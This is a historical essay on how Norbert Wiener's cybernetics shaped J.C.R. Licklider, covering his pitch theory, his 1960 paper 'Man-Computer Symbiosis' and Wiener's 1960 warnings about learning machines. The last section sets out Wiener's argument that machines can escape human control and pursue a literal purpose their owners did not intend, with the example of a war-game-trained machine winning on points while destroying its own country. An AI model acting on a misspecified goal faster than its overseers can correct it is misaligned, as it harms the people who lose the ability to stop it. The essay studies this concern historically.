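# Norbert Wiener's influence on J.C.R. Licklider and the idea of man-computer symbiosis

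## Wiener's theory of feedback and Licklider's place in his circle, 1943–1956

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. J.C.R. Licklider (1915–1990) was an American psychologist of hearing who turned to computers in middle age. His paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", published in March 1960, proposed a close partnership in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work of thinking. From 1962 he ran the Pentagon office that paid for much of the early research on interactive computing. The two men worked in the same city after the Second World War and both worked at MIT from 1950, and writers on the origins of the internet have looked for the source of Licklider's idea in Wiener's work.

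The evidence for that link varies in quality. The mathematics in a theory of hearing that Licklider published in 1951 shows one debt to Wiener. Most of the other evidence is what Licklider and his contemporaries remembered about forty years later.

### Anti-aircraft guns and the idea of feedback

Wiener was a child prodigy who took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and made his name in pure mathematics. During the war he worked on how to hit aircraft from the ground. A gunner has to aim where the plane will be when the shell arrives. If the plane flies at 150 metres a second and the shell takes ten seconds, that place is a kilometre and a half ahead, and the pilot may swerve in the meantime. Wiener had an advantage because he had already helped to develop equations for using knowledge of one region to predict behaviour in another, as Hauben (1996) explains from Wiener's memoirs in *Norbert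 Wiener, J.C.R. Licklider and the Global Communications Network*. Wiener pictured radar supplying the plane's track, a calculating device working out where to aim, and motors turning the gun to match.

Wiener saw that the motors on a gun turret mattered for the aiming instruction they passed on, though engineers had always treated them as power machinery. He came to regard the computer, too, as a device "concerned more with messages than with power". On this view, the gunner, gun and target form a single loop of messages. The target's position goes to the gunner, the gunner's adjustment goes to the gun, and the size of the miss comes back. The loop keeps the same structure if a radar set and a calculator replace the gunner, so one description covers both the human and the mechanical version. Wiener went on to think of the brain and nervous system in much the same terms as a computing machine.

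Such a loop works by feedback, which means using the measured result of one action to correct the next. If the aim is off by 8 metres and each correction removes half of the remaining error, the error falls to 4 metres, then 2, then 1. More generally, if each step removes a share k of the error e, the next error is (1 − k) × e, where k is one half in this example. The correction depends only on the measured error, so it works the same way whether wind or a worn gear caused the miss.

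Whether the gun settles on the target depends on the strength of the correction, k. With k at 1.5, the gun swings past the target every time, but the error still shrinks, running 8, −4, 2, −1. With k at 2.5, every correction makes the error larger, and it runs 8, −12, 18, −27.

Wiener set out the general idea of feedback in 1943 in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a paper he wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow, and then in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. He took the name from the Greek word for a steersman, who watches the ship drift off course and moves the rudder to bring it back. Dubberly and Pangaro, two writers on design, quote a passage in which Wiener applies the idea to conversation. He held that giving an order to a machine is not essentially different from giving one to a person, since in both cases an order goes out and a signal of compliance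 returns. He therefore regarded control in engineering as "a chapter in the theory of messages". In his preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener treated the role of feedback in both engineering and biology as well established.

Wiener's machine in that passage takes an order and reports that it has complied. It does not help anyone decide what the order should be, which is the part that would interest Licklider, so the passage is weak evidence that Wiener anticipated his partnership of people and computers. Wiener did supply a vocabulary for describing a person and a machine as two ends of one exchange, and Licklider spent several years among people who used it.

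### The weekly meetings in Cambridge

In 1944 Wiener gathered neurophysiologists, communications engineers and builders of computing machines at Princeton for an informal session. He found them willing to learn each other's subjects, and the session led to two series of meetings, one in New York and one in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Jerome Wiesner, later president of MIT, described the Cambridge series in a recollection that Hauben quotes from the record of a 1994 symposium for Wiener's centenary. Wiener began talking about a seminar in the winter of 1947 and convened the first weekly dinner meeting in the spring of 1948. At that meeting, engineers, psychologists, philosophers, doctors and mathematicians all tried to have their say, which reminded Wiesner of the tower of Babel. After that, one member each week gave a short summary of his own research while the others interrupted with questions.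 The dinners went on for several years, and Wiesner thought that the members gradually came to understand each other's jargon and even to believe Wiener's view that communication was universal.

Licklider was then a lecturer at Harvard, in his early thirties. He had studied physics, mathematics and psychology in St. Louis, written a doctoral thesis on the hearing centres of the cat's brain, and spent the war in Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, which was trying to make speech intelligible over bad aircraft radios. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), two historians asked him how he had become interested in digital machines, which compute with separate numbers, after years with analog ones, which compute with continuously varying voltages. He began by describing the "tremendous intellectual ferment" in Cambridge after the war and Wiener's weekly circle of 40 or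 50 people, to which he was "a faithful adherent". While still at Harvard, he also audited a series of Wiener's lectures at MIT and attached himself to a faculty group there that discussed cybernetics.

Licklider, a psychologist, found some of this hard to follow. He used to travel by car with Walter Rosenblith, who also studied hearing, and a younger man, Fred Webster. They would discuss the subject on the way down, then listen. On the way back, Licklider said, Rosenblith "would more or less explain it to me". In Hauben's retelling, the friends criticised each session and shared what each had understood from his own discipline, which makes the exchange sound more equal than Licklider did. The transcript is also vaguer than most retellings. It has gaps where Licklider named the lectures, and it does not make clear whether the drives were to Wiener's circle, to the lectures or to the faculty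 group.

Robert Fano, an MIT engineer who later worked closely with Licklider, also describes him as an "assiduous participant" in Wiener's weekly gatherings. According to Fano's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, he learned the tools of Wiener's statistical theory of communication there and soon put them to use. Fano draws on the 1988 interview for other episodes, so his account of this one may not be fully independent. Still, nobody seems to have had a reason to invent the attendance, and Licklider's admission that he needed the material explained to him does not sound like embellishment. His frequent attendance is about as certain as recollection can make it, but it is less clear which ideas he took from the gatherings. In the interview he connected the circle with his interest in digital machines ("Digital stuff was big in all of that"), but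 in the same answer he also credited MIT's Whirlwind computer and the Harvard computer builder Howard Aiken.

One later episode suggests that Licklider valued the form of the meetings as much as their content. At Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the acoustics firm he joined in 1957, he had an Air Force project to work out what engineers and scientists meant by the word "system". He brought in good thinkers from several fields, hoping for "a kind of miniature Wiener circle". By his own account, the project took many hours and he could not say what came of it. This is modest evidence, but Licklider named Wiener's circle as his model without being prompted.

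### A guest at the Macy conferences

The New York series was the better known of the two. Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation held ten conferences, the later ones titled "Cybernetics", at which mathematicians and engineers met psychologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists. Dubberly and Pangaro list Licklider among the participants, along with Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Readers could easily take this list to mean that Licklider attended regularly.

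The attendance lists in the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the Macy conferences show that Licklider attended only the seventh, on 23 and 24 March 1950, as a guest. The society warns that its lists of core members are incomplete but considers the guest lists definitive. The published transactions confirm that he spoke there. His talk on how much speech can be distorted before listeners stop understanding it, *The Manner in Which and Extent to Which Speech Can Be Distorted*, fills pages 203 to 247 of Claus Pias's complete edition. The discussion ranged as far as emotional tone and the speech of parrots, before Shannon presented a paper on redundancy in printed English. Wiener had belonged to the core group from the start but dropped out before the eighth conference in March 1951. He and Licklider therefore spent at most two days together at the Macy conferences.

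Licklider's March 1950 talk to the cyberneticians does not show Wiener's influence either. He presented a result from his own work at Harvard during and just after the war. He had clipped recordings of speech so severely that only the instants at which the sound wave crossed between positive and negative survived. Listeners could still understand most of the speech, so those crossings had to carry most of the information needed to understand it. Licklider published his wartime findings between 1946 and 1948 and received a patent for the discovery.

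That July he moved to MIT as an associate professor of electrical engineering and began building a group of experimental psychologists. He also took readily to military research, joining a summer study on undersea warfare in 1950. He became the "token psychologist" on Project Charles, the air-defence study behind the SAGE warning system. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) dates this to 1951. His research contracts came mainly from the Air Force.

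Wiener, by then Licklider's colleague, took the opposite position on military work. In his introduction to a reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the historian Steve Heims writes that Wiener openly refused any further work connected with the military and avoided government and corporate money that might compromise his independence. Heims adds that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues thought him an eccentric outside mathematics. In these years Licklider appears to have adopted Wiener's methods but not his politics.

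### The duplex theory of pitch

The methods are easiest to see in Licklider's theory of how people hear pitch, published in 1951. Fano, an engineer who knew the mathematics, traces the theory to the correlation functions that Wiener had promoted and to Licklider's own observation that nerves could compute them.

Autocorrelation measures how closely a signal matches a delayed copy of itself. If x(t) is the strength of the signal at time t, and τ is the delay, then the autocorrelation over a stretch of time T is

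r(τ) = (1/T) ∫ x(t) · x(t − τ) dt, taken over the stretch T.

The autocorrelation function is the average product of a signal and a copy of itself delayed by τ. When the two line up, peaks multiply peaks and troughs multiply troughs, so the products are positive and the average is high. When they are out of step, some or all of the products are negative and the average falls. A signal that repeats every few milliseconds therefore gives a high value when the delay equals its period. Wiener's prediction theory relies on the same function, because how well a plane's past track forecasts its position ten seconds ahead depends on how strongly the track correlates with itself at a delay of ten seconds.

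The theory had to explain a well-known puzzle called the missing fundamental. If a loudspeaker plays tones of 600, 800 and 1,000 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) together, a listener tends to hear a pitch of 200 Hz, although the sound contains no 200 Hz tone. According to *A Neuronal Network Model for Pitch Selectivity and Representation*, the pitch is the greatest common divisor of the frequencies present, which in this example is 200 Hz.

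Autocorrelation gives the same answer without division. Each tone matches its delayed copy perfectly (a value of 1) when the delay is a whole number of its cycles, and is exactly opposed to it (−1) at the half-cycles in between. If the three tones are equally loud, the whole sound's autocorrelation, scaled so that a perfect match is 1, is the average of the three tones' autocorrelations.

| Delay | 600 Hz | 800 Hz | 1,000 Hz | Whole sound |
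|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 ms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2.5 ms | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| 3.75 ms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After 5 milliseconds the tones have completed exactly three, four and five cycles. This is the first delay at which all of them match their copies at once, so the autocorrelation returns to its full height. According to *Understanding Pitch Perception as a Hierarchical Process with Top-Down Modulation*, models of this kind rest on the principle that the perceived pitch corresponds roughly to one divided by the repetition period. Here, one divided by 0.005 seconds is 200 Hz.

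Licklider's own contribution was to see that a nervous system could do the calculation, at least approximately, as the sound came in. Each junction between cells and each thin fibre delays a nerve impulse slightly, so the signal reaches each successive neuron in a chain a little later. If every link adds half a millisecond, the tenth carries the signal as it was 5 milliseconds earlier.

Neurons can multiply because their signals are close to all-or-nothing. If an impulse counts as 1 and silence as 0, the product of two signals is 1 only when both are 1, so a neuron that fires only when a direct impulse and a delayed one arrive together is multiplying them. A cell whose excitation builds up with each coincidence and drains away between them can provide the average. With one such detector for each delay, the most active one marks the period of the sound.

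The theory is "duplex" because it combines this analysis by timing with an older one by place. Different frequencies excite different positions along the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, so the ear sorts a sound by frequency before the timing analysis begins. Licklider added the timing analysis, which gives each sound a map with frequency on one axis and delay on the other.

Fano credited Wiener with the correlation mathematics, and the central operation in Licklider's published theory is the one Wiener had been teaching. The neural wiring had at least one other precedent. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress had proposed that the brain locates sounds by comparing their arrival times at the two ears, using delays and coincidence detectors. *Time Is of the Essence*, a 2022 review of timing in the nervous system, describes the Jeffress and Licklider designs as the first neural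 network models to account for any large body of facts about perception. Licklider could have combined Jeffress's delays and coincidence detectors with the mathematics he learned from Wiener.

Researchers still build on Licklider's theory of pitch. *Learning Pitch with STDP* sorts modern models of pitch into two classes, those that match a sound against stored patterns and those that test it for self-similarity, and places the descendants of Licklider's theory in the second. In 2026 *Temporal codes and recurrent timing nets for rhythmic expectancy* extended the same approach, with its arrays of neural delays and coincidence detectors, from pitch to musical rhythm. It is less certain that the brain contains Licklider's map. Researchers at Apple, who used his representation to make pictures of sound, noted little evidence that the brain computes any such image, though they found the resemblance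 between what they saw and heard striking enough to pursue.

In 1956 Licklider extended the scheme to a "triplex" theory that included hearing with two ears. He used cross-correlation, another function Fano credits to Wiener, which applies the same three operations to two different signals: delay the sound at one ear, multiply it by the sound at the other, and average. By then he was modelling the brain on a large collection of analog equipment at MIT, some of it passed on by colleagues who no longer thought it was any good.

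## How Licklider arrived at "Man-Computer Symbiosis", 1957–1960

Analog equipment proved too inflexible for the brain models Licklider wanted to build. He did not yet know digital computing, but his air-defence work had put him among people who did, and by 1957 he had decided to learn it. His air-defence work and his dismay at how he spent his working hours did much to shape "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which he published in 1960, but Wiener's influence on the paper is harder to establish.

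### From air defence to a "truly SAGE" system

SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was the US air-defence system of the 1950s. Its computers combined reports from many radars, located enemy bombers and supplied directions for fighters to intercept them. Fano explains that people still had to watch the tracks and guide the pilots, so the project had plenty of work for experimental psychologists. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Licklider and a young engineer, Herbert Weiss, formed a group of about half psychologists and half electrical engineers to build usable displays. In the demonstration system, operators viewed radar data on large screens and pointed a light gun at a location to select it. The first powerful digital computer Licklider saw up close therefore responded to people immediately.

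In SAGE, radar, computer, controller and fighter formed a loop resembling the one Wiener had analysed for anti-aircraft guns. But the two military problems were themselves similar, so the resemblance is no evidence that Licklider understood SAGE through Wiener.

Lincoln Laboratory also had the TX-2, a transistor computer with a display and a light pen, which Wesley Clark had designed for direct use by one person at a time. Clark urged Licklider to spend a couple of hours a day at it. Licklider probably did not discover his idea at the console, since he told Aspray and Norberg that he got his hands on the Lincoln machines only "a little bit" and "did not get hours". But the machines convinced him that he had to have one. Clark likewise recalled giving a demonstration and leaving Licklider to draw his own conclusions.

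Licklider practiced programming at BBN on the LGP-30, a cheap, error-prone digital computer. He programmed it with a model that his analog computer solved 30 times a second, and the run took two and a half days. If that run produced one solution, the LGP-30 was about six million times slower. In 1959 BBN received the prototype PDP-1, a small computer descended from the Lincoln designs, and Licklider had most of the time on it.

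By then he had already written down much of the idea in a proposal he sent to the Air Force in 1957, "The Truly SAGE System or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking". An encyclopedia entry, *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, describes the plan as a set of "information centers", each with a large computer and a very extensive memory, connected by telecommunication lines. Several people would use each computer at once through time-sharing, which divides a computer's time among its users. These users would be scientists and engineers working on their own problems, whereas SAGE's operators all followed one fixed procedure. Licklider listed a study of creative thinking among the steps towards building the system.

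The phrase "man-computer symbiosis" came a year later out of an Air Force committee on the roles of men in future systems. Licklider reported on the committee's behalf in November 1958. He began with a parody in which a president presses a golden button and the computer replies that it is glad he asked. He then argued that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own for many years, so the Air Force needed research on how people and computers communicate. He reused parts of the report in 1960 but took the argument out of its military setting.

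*IRE Transactions on Human Factors in Electronics* received *Man-Computer Symbiosis* on 13 January 1960 and published it that March as the first article in its first issue. In a note on the paper's opening page, Licklider said that most of the support for the background work came from an Air Force research contract.

### The time study and the hundred graphs

In the spring and summer of 1957, while also working on the SAGE proposal, Licklider tried to record what a technical person does during working hours. He had found many studies of problem solving but nothing like engineers' time-and-motion studies of factory work. He used himself as the only subject. Keeping the records soon became his main activity, and he gave up the detail he had planned so that he would not have to record the record-keeping too.

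Licklider estimated that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case, he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech at different levels of noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to put the results into comparable form, and then took a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

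Licklider's 85% figure is best taken as one researcher's honest impression. He conceded that the sampling was inadequate and hoped that he was not typical. He published no hours, no categories and no rule for deciding when preparation ended and thinking began, and he was already proposing a machine to take over the preparation. Some of that preparation may also have involved more thinking than he supposed, since a person who plots a graph by hand can notice things while doing it.

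Even so, the 85% of his time that went to preparation explains why Licklider expected so much from computers. If a computer did all the preparation instantly, he could finish the same work in 15% of the time, almost seven times as fast. He thought the gain might be larger, because he had been choosing problems "to an embarrassingly great extent" by whether the clerical work was feasible.

A second experience made the same impression on him. Jerry Elkind, one of Licklider's graduate students, had run experiments on manual tracking, in which a person works a control to follow a moving target. Elkind was fairly sure that his data contained a pattern, but the results filled a stack of graph paper and nobody could see them all at once. They marked each data point with a heavy blob, laid about a hundred sheets on the floor of an MIT building, and looked down from a mezzanine. Licklider recalled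 in 1988 that "then it was obvious what was going on."

Tracking is close to the job of Wiener's wartime gunner, so the graphs came from a field in which feedback was a central idea. But the lesson Licklider drew from them was about the labour that had to come before a moment of insight, not about feedback.

Fano puts these events in a different order. He writes in his memoir that Licklider's vision came from learning to program and from frustration with the available modelling tools, and that Licklider then checked it with a "detailed and lengthy" analysis of his own work. This does not fit the dates well, because Licklider made the study in 1957, before he had the PDP-1. He also described it as less detailed than he had intended. Frustration with analog models may still have prompted him, since he already felt it before he left MIT.

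### What the paper argued

Licklider opened "Man-Computer Symbiosis" with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. Biologists call such a close union of unlike organisms symbiosis, and he hoped that people and computers would form one. The comparison is loose because he did not say how the computer would benefit. He used it to distinguish his proposal from two others.

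"Man-Computer Symbiosis" distinguished its subject from the "mechanically extended man", a phrase Licklider took from the engineer J.D. North. In older systems the operator supplied all the initiative and judgement, and the machine only extended an arm or an eye. Automation had since reversed these roles in some systems, leaving people to do whatever the designers had failed to automate. Licklider called such systems "semi-automatic", the word in SAGE's name, and his 1958 report had complained that SAGE was too much a matter of men aiding the machine.

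Licklider also distinguished symbiosis from artificial intelligence. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar mistakes. Licklider conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, which he thought entirely possible. He argued for a partnership between people and computers in the years before that happened.

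Computers in 1960 solved problems that someone had fully worked out beforehand, and they stopped when they met a case the programmer had not foreseen. Licklider wanted them to help earlier, while a person was still working out what the problem was, by exposing flaws in the reasoning along the way. He also wanted them to work fast enough for decisions that could not wait. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives a sheet of numbers 20 feet long, by which time the battle is over.

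Licklider based the division of work on what he saw as the strengths of people and computers. People are slow and error-prone but flexible, and their nervous systems do many things at once. Computers are fast and accurate but could then perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time.

| Part of the work | People | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Set goals, ask questions, form hypotheses | Turn hypotheses into models that can be tested |
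| Using evidence | Indicate roughly which data matter | Transform the data, run the models, plot the results |
| Judging | Define the criteria and evaluate the results | Make elementary evaluations where the statistics allow |
| Meeting the unexpected | Handle very unlikely situations and fill gaps in the program | Help with diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a secondary role |

Very unlikely situations mattered because there were so many of them. If a thousand independent mishaps each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening on a given day, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. Licklider did not regard the whole division of labor between people and computers as permanent. People would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years", and he expected the human and computer contributions often to blend until nobody could separate them.

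Most of the paper deals with obstacles. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many users would have to share it. Licklider foresaw a "thinking center" in 10 or 15 years that would combine shared computing with the work of a library, and then a network of such centers. Storing a useful part of the technical literature in computer memory would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars, so he planned to leave most of it in books. He also wanted computers to find things by name or pattern without searching through everything in order. His example was the "trie" memory of his colleague Edward Fredkin, which stores a word as a chain of letters and finds it by following the chain. "Man" and "many" share their first three links.

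Licklider thought input and output equipment was the least advanced part of computing, with controls somewhat behind displays. He knew of no computer equipment as convenient as a pencil and pad, and he asked for a surface on which a person and a computer could both draw and write. He also took speech seriously, because nobody could expect a general or a company president to stop work and learn to type. He thought company presidents could usually wait for a briefing, but a military commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision. A speech system would have to recognise about 2,000 words, and he reported that several organisations would gladly try to build one in five years.

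Licklider took his forecast for the partnership as a whole from an Air Force study group, which expected machines to do significant military thinking alone by 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. He added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500," a range so wide that he was committed to little more than the order of events, but he thought those years should be the most creative in human history. The estimate was not fully independent, since Licklider had given the Air Force much the same argument, in nearly the same words, when he spoke for its committee in 1958.

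### Pencils, smog and the debt to Wiener

"Man-Computer Symbiosis" mentions Wiener by name once, in its discussion of language, which Licklider thought might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. He wrote that people instruct computers by listing steps but instruct one another by naming a goal. His example was a trip from Boston to Los Angeles. Travellers don't write down every turn before they leave. Instead, "to paraphrase Wiener", they keep trying to decrease "the amount by which they are not yet in the smog".

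The original passage is in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, where Wiener considers what happens when he picks up a pencil. He does not know which muscles he is using, and even an anatomist could hardly contract them one by one at will. He wills himself to pick up the pencil, and his movement then reduces, at each stage, "the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up". Licklider kept the odd phrasing but changed the goal, so he evidently knew the passage well.

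He was borrowing more than a turn of phrase. Wiener's point was that an action can succeed without a list of steps, provided that something reports how much remains to be done. Patients who lose the sense of where their limbs are, and cannot make up for it by sight or some other means, cannot pick up the pencil however much they want to. This explains why an instruction by goal can be so short. If a road is closed, a traveller with a fixed list of turns is stuck, while one who can tell how far away Los Angeles is will try another road. Feedback supplies the steps that the instruction leaves out. (Reducing the distance at every stage is not quite enough, since the way round a closed road may lead east for a while.)

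Licklider saw two ways to give computers goals. One was to write programs that find their own way to a stated result, which applied Wiener's idea directly. He thought such programs had so far achieved only a "demonstration in principle". The other was to let a person call up ready-made routines by name as the work required. The person would look at each result and choose the next routine, so the feedback would run through the human partner. Licklider expected this second approach to come sooner, though few people were pursuing it.

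Two other phrases in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" may also reflect Wiener's influence. Licklider introduced the distinction between goals and steps as a different principle of "communication and control", words from the subtitle of *Cybernetics*. He also called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", as a communications engineer might describe a bad telephone line. By 1960, however, many engineers wrote this way, and Shannon had done as much as Wiener to spread the vocabulary, so these phrases are consistent with Wiener's influence but don't establish it.

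"Man-Computer Symbiosis" has 27 references, none of them to Wiener. This is weak evidence against his influence, because Licklider was not documenting where his ideas came from. He gave no source for time-sharing, for example. Fourteen of the references are to programs that solve problems, play chess, learn or recognise patterns, eight are to research on speech, and one is to Webster's dictionary for the meaning of "symbiosis". Licklider could also paraphrase Wiener without a citation because his readers were likely to know Wiener's book.

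### Did Licklider answer a question of Wiener's?

Jay Hauben argues in *Norbert Wiener, J.C.R. Licklider and the Global Communications Network* that Wiener's work raised the question of which functions belong to people and which to machines, and that Licklider's time study led to an answer. The subjects do match, but the quotation Hauben relies on comes from *God & Golem, Inc.*, which Wiener published in 1964, four years after "Man-Computer Symbiosis". Hauben also seems to join two sentences that are a few pages apart in the book. In the first, Wiener calls the proper assignment of functions one of the great problems of the future. In the second, he asks for an independent study of systems with both human and mechanical elements, and then adds that he thinks such a study "is already under way".

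In his 1964 book, Wiener divides work between people and machines much as Licklider had. He says that the machine is faster and more uniform, that the brain is better with vague ideas, and that each should do what suits it. Hauben's example of Wiener foreseeing a partnership, in which a human expert checks a translating machine's output, comes from the discussion of translation in the same book. If either man influenced the other on this point, the dates make it more likely that Licklider influenced Wiener. But Wiener does not name Licklider there, and by then a whole field, engineering psychology, was studying how to divide the work.

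Hauben's case would be stronger with a statement from before 1960, and Wiener's earlier books come close to one. In *Cybernetics* he noted that a human gun-pointer is often an essential part of a fire-control system, so designers need to know how gun-pointers behave in order to "incorporate them mathematically into the machines they control". But this treats the person as a component to allow for. In a passage from *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), reprinted by Brain Pickings (2018), he expected messages between people and machines to play a growing part in society, but he did not say how the two should divide the work.

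In 1940, however, Wiener had recommended the kind of computer that Licklider found so unhelpful in 1960, one that runs undisturbed from start to finish. He sent the engineer Vannevar Bush a set of recommendations for computing machines, which he later summarised in *Cybernetics*. One was that there should be "no human intervention" between entering the data and taking off the results. Wiener wanted to solve equations quickly and was not laying down a rule for all computers.

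In 1988, Aspray and Norberg asked Licklider whether the paper had come from his research on libraries. He said that it "didn't come out of any particular research" but stated a general notion, that work divides into a creative part and a routine part that a computer could do. He based this notion on his measurements of himself and on the episode with Elkind's graphs, and he did not mention Wiener.

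Licklider's answer is the most direct testimony there is, and it weakens any claim that Wiener supplied the central idea. But it leaves out SAGE, the 1957 proposal and the 1958 report, all of which contributed to the paper. Elsewhere in the interview, Licklider said he had probably first heard of time-sharing from a British speaker at a conference in Paris in about 1960, although he had used the term in his own manuscript in 1957. Since he had forgotten that, he could also have forgotten a debt to Wiener, especially one absorbed over years of weekly meetings.

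The paper's funding may connect it to Wiener. A note on its first page credits a contract from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which also paid for the BBN project on "systems" that Licklider had tried to run as a miniature Wiener circle. If a single contract covered both, some of the thinking behind the paper took place in a group he had modelled on Wiener's. The note gives only the contract's number and sponsor, so it doesn't show whether this was the case.

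## Wiener's warnings and Licklider's programme, 1960–1968

On 27 December 1959, Wiener told a scientific meeting in Chicago that learning machines could escape the control of the people who built them. Licklider's journal received his manuscript on symbiosis on 13 January 1960 and published it in March. *Science* published Wiener's lecture on 6 May. Neither work is a reply to the other. Neither man mentioned the other's text, and Licklider had been making much the same case for symbiosis since 1958.

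### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used evidence from checkers to argue against the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in. People who held this belief assumed that they could always interrupt a machine and change its course, so they dismissed the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to dominate mankind.

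Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned. Such a program scores each legal move by multiplying each advantage, such as mobility or pieces gained, by a weight and adding up the results. It then plays the move with the highest total. If the weights never change, a trick that beats the program once will always beat it. A learning program reviews past games and looks for weights that fit the wins better than the losses.

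In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gave 9, 4 and 4 as possible weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, with 10, 3 and 2 as an alternative. If one move gains a point of command and another gains a point of mobility and two pieces, the second move scores higher under the original weights, by 12 to 9, but the first scores higher under the alternative, by 10 to 7. The programmer wrote the rule for adjusting the weights but did not choose either move.

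After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers program could beat its programmer. Wiener admitted that it was clumsy in the endgame and that chess programs still played only at the level of a fair amateur. Even so, he concluded that learning machines had escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

Wiener also argued that a machine does not have to be more intelligent than people to be dangerous, because it may finish before they understand what it is doing. They might eventually work out its reasons, but too late for their criticism to be useful. Wiener returned here to patients who cannot stand, even though their muscles are sound, because they have lost the sense of where their limbs are. Someone with an off switch but no timely information is in much the same state.

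He next argued that a machine pursues the purpose people give it, which may not be the one they want. An owner who sets a bottle factory to maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's most serious case was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If a game gave points for enemy bases destroyed and took none away for cities lost at home, the machine might win on points while destroying its own country.

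Finally, Wiener compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a duller Roman master. This is the weakest step in the argument if it depends on the slave having wishes of his own, since Wiener did not show that machines would have any. But the bottle factory could ruin its owner without having wishes, and a master who relies on advice he cannot check may end up following it whatever the adviser wants.

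### Coupling, speed and goals

Licklider took the phrase "two dissimilar organisms" from a dictionary definition of symbiosis. He saw the dissimilarity as the reason for the partnership, since each could supply what the other lacked. Wiener expected disastrous results wherever people coupled "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" in pursuit of a common purpose. He added that the results would be "unsatisfactory" if the two communicated incompletely about that purpose.

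Wiener probably did not mean the first of those sentences literally, since it would then condemn every such coupling, including Licklider's. The stories he told just before it are about wishes that leave something out, and he belonged to a group that was developing artificial limbs. He described an artificial hand that, though foreign to the body, could exchange signals with it in both directions. Electrical signals in the forearm muscles control the hand, and pressure gauges in its fingers could drive vibrators on the skin of the stump, restoring a kind of touch.

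Licklider also thought communication between people and computers was a serious obstacle. He expected it to delay their partnership, whereas Wiener feared that people would go ahead without overcoming it.

Wiener and Licklider disagreed more about speed. Licklider treated the mismatch between people and computers as a problem of cost, which time-sharing would solve. Wiener thought the mismatch was dangerous, whichever partner was faster.

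The earlier example of a corrector that removes half of each error shows why. Suppose that it now acts on readings three steps old, and that the error has stood at 8 for some time. (Wiener gave no figures, and this example is not his.) If eₙ is the error at step n, the rule is

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − ½ × eₙ₋₃

and the error runs

8, 4, 0, −4, −8, −10, −10, −8, −4, 1, 6, 10, 12.

After two corrections the error is zero, but the corrector still reads 8 and subtracts another 4. By the time it reads zero, the error is −10. At the end of the run the error is larger than at the start, and the swings keep growing even though no part has failed.

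With fresh readings, the corrector settles as long as it removes less than twice the error at each step. With readings three steps old, the limit falls to about 0.445 times the error, so removing half is too much. Removing a quarter works: the error swings to −3 and then dies away. A slow partner can therefore keep control by making small changes, provided there is time for them. The delay, counted in steps, grows with the speed of the machine. Someone who takes three seconds to react is three steps behind a machine that takes one step a second, and 3,000 steps behind one that takes a thousand.

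Time-sharing helps with part of this. At a shared console, Licklider's imaginary commander might have had an answer in seconds instead of a week, and many more chances to correct it. But he still wouldn't see what the computer did between answers. A computer that does 100,000 additions a second does 10,000 in a tenth of a second. This unseen work matters a great deal if the computer can fire a missile, but hardly at all if it only produces a graph, which does no harm until somebody acts on it.

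Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years", but he did not say what would happen after that. Wiener had doubts even about the early years. He wrote that if people could not interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really desired and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Licklider knew that people often cannot say at first what they want. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the difficulty is to find the question, and he wanted computers to help people find it. But he was thinking mostly of a researcher at a console, who asks a badly framed question, gets a useless graph and tries again, losing only a few minutes, while Wiener was thinking of cases with no second attempt. Licklider's own example of a military commander with ten minutes to decide falls between the two, and Wiener's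 objection applies to it more strongly than Licklider acknowledged.

### Arthur Samuel's reply

Samuel, whose program had supplied Wiener's main example, replied to him in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of his reply, which begins "A machine is not a genie." Samuel argued that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, produces only what has been put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. He said that to think otherwise was to believe in magic or to regard the human will as an illusion.

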